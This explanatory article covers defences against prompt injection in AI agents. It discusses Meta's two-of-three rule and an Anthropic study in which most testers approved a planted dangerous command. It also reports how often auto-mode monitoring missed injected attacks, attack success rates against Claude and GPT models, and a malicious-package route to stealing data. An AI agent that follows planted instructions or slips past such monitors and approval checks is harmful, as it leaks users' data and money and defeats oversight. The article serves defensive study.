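- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to approve what the agent does.

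The developer of an agent that manages a mailbox could let it read messages only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real emails, or let it read everything but have the user approve each draft to an unknown recipient. All three would prevent a spam email from making the agent forward the user's private messages, but a test environment is of little use to someone who wants their real mailbox managed.

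The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because its third property includes any change the agent can make. An agent that reads web pages and can pay for things has all three properties, and so needs supervision, if its developer counts a payment account as a sensitive system. If the developer counts only private data, the agent can run without supervision, and a fake licence page could still trick it into paying the $3. Meta leaves this judgement to the developer and reports no measurements of how well the rule works.

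An agent can follow the rule and still be used in a misdirection attack on a reader. The research assistant in Meta's example has only two of the properties, because it browses the web without access to private accounts, but it can still pass on a malicious link. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer. It also warns that users may confirm warnings blindly, which is a serious weakness because the rule relies on human approval for the riskiest tasks.

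### How well people check an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this weakness. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but did not know its purpose. They worked with Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

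Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, would have blocked the command in 937 cases (89%), including 800 in which the tester approved it. In only six cases did the tester refuse a command that the check would have allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the automated check alone.

People also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

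The testers may have been less careful than usual because a mistake in the test environment could not damage anything of their own. However, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which is some evidence that the problem also occurs in actual use. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to occasional, larger questions, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

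The study tested requests to run commands, but its result is also relevant to link warnings. A person who has to approve fifty links in an afternoon may stop reading the addresses. OpenAI warns only about addresses it has not seen on the public web, which should help because people will see fewer warnings.

### Replacing the person with an automated check

Claude Code's auto mode examines each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It also scans the text that tools return for planted instructions and warns Claude if it finds any. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

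The check is itself a model and can make mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The 89% from the experiment with the testers is also incomplete, because Anthropic did not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked.

In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks had goals such as stealing data or money, and each of the 72 scenarios ran ten times. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in Codex with a check comparable to auto mode's. The test did not include the extra safeguards in either company's browser extension.

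The result is better evidence about the models than about auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI's version made a much more visible difference on GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a check.

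Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so the more cautious reading is that the attacks succeeded in none of the 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to 5% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. He also doubts that it could stop a malicious package whose instructions include downloading some files with a certain tool before running the tests. That is a normal requirement for a package, but this tool would send out all the data it could find.

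A person would probably approve that step too. Willison therefore prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If a coding agent needs a password for a cloud service, for instance, he recommends an account separate from the company's live systems, with a strict spending limit. The malicious tool could still steal the password, but the thief could not do much with it.
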